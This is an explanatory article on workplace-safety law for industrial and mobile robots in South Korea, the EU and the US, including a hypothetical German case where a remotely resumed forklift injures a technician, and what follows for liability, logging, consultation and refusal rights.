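South Korea's workplace safety standards include rules specifically for industrial robots. They generally require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a robot, with sensors or safety mats where a conveyor leaves a gap. The labour ministry can waive the fence if it accepts that the robot meets Korean or internationally used safety standards. The fence rule suits fixed arms much better than robots that move across a whole hall.

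Before anyone repairs, cleans or adjusts a robot within its range of movement, the employer must stop it and make sure nobody else can start it. The employer can lock the start switch and keep the key separately, or attach a warning sign. Investigators will probably examine whether anyone took either precaution in Goseong, where a machine restarted with a contractor's employee inside.

Senior managers can also face criminal charges. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, if a worker dies because a manager failed to provide the required safety system, the manager can be sentenced to at least a year in prison or fined up to 1 billion won, and the company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The law also protects contractors' workers at sites the company controls.

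### One injury and four companies

Suppose a German plant buys a new mixed fleet in 2027. A technician goes to repair a stalled shelf-carrying robot, presses the pause button on a forklift from another maker, and kneels between the two. An operator notices a late delivery and sends a command to resume, which the forklift's settings allow to end a manual pause. Because the forklift was about to set down a pallet, its scanner does not stop it, and it breaks the technician's leg.

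| Company | Main duties | Question for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Prevent dangerous unexpected starts, allow for foreseeable misuse, explain remaining risks | Could the maker foresee that people would rely on the pause button? |
| Orchestration supplier | Deliver software that works as agreed, and meet machinery rules if it performs a safety function | Could the operator see that a person had paused the forklift? |
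| Integrator | Assess how the machines interact, if the installation legally counts as one machine | Who allowed remote commands to end a manual pause? |
| Employer | Assess the work, provide safe equipment, train staff, make machines safe before repairs | Why did the repair begin without an emergency stop or a closed aisle? |

The integrator's position is the least certain. Under the Machinery Regulation, several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole" for the same purpose. Shared traffic control supports treating the fleet as one machine, but each robot can usually deliver its load without the others. If the fleet counts as one machine, somebody has to take on the manufacturer's duties for the whole, including assessing how the robots interact. This could be the integrator, or the plant if it built the system for its own use. Stop controls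 would also have to stop linked equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running.

A company that later makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Editing a map probably doesn't qualify unless it creates a new hazard that requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The employer would still have to assess the new map under workplace law.

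The technician would receive compensation from Germany's statutory accident insurance, whoever was at fault. In return, employees generally can't sue their employer for a workplace injury unless the employer caused it intentionally. The insurer can try to recover its costs from the other companies, and from the employer in cases of gross negligence.

The technician could also claim against the makers of defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The technician would have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A forklift sold in 2024 falls under the 1985 directive, so both directives could apply to an accident that also involved a newer product.

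A US technician would be in a similar position. Workers' compensation would replace most claims against the employer, and state law would govern claims against the suppliers. Whether software counts as a product depends on the state and the case.

The outcome may depend on who sent the resume command and what the operator's screen showed. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to log interventions and versions of safety software for five years after each software upload. Self-evolving machines must keep data on safety decisions available for a year. These logs are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, and the logging duty doesn't clearly cover ordinary traffic messages such as the resume command. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine builders cited unclear wording and missing standards in asking to postpone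 the five-year log rule and other security requirements, but the Omnibus did not postpone the log rule.

The plant's contracts should therefore specify who stores commands and screen data, for how long, and who may read them. If a cloud supplier deletes messages after 30 days (an assumed figure), the evidence could disappear before the technician is back at work. Contracts can also settle who approves settings and who pays for lost production, which the new directive doesn't cover, but they can't take away the technician's rights under that directive.

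### Information, consultation and refusal

EU law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology. In a German plant with a works council, the employer also needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log that shows which operator resumed the forklift can fall under this rule. The plant and the council could agree to keep such logs for accident investigations and bar managers from using them to rate staff.

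US employers have no general duty to consult workers before they buy robots. If the workers have a union, the employer usually has to bargain at least over how the robots affect working conditions. The outcome then depends on the contract and the union's strength.

In South Korea, Hyundai Motor's union declared in January 2026 that no humanoid robot would enter the company's plants without a union-management agreement. Hyundai presents the robots as a way to relieve people of dangerous and repetitive work. Since March 2026, Korean law has allowed labour disputes over business decisions that affect working conditions. Unions had campaigned for the change, while employers' groups warned that it would let workers strike over investment decisions.

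Workers in all three places can refuse work in some dangerous situations. EU law protects workers who leave their workstation when facing serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and Korean law lets workers stop and leave when an accident is imminent. US protection is narrower and generally applies only if a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has asked the employer to remove the danger where possible, and has no time to get an inspection. The technician beside the forklift might have met these conditions, but only if somebody had explained that a remote command could end the pause.
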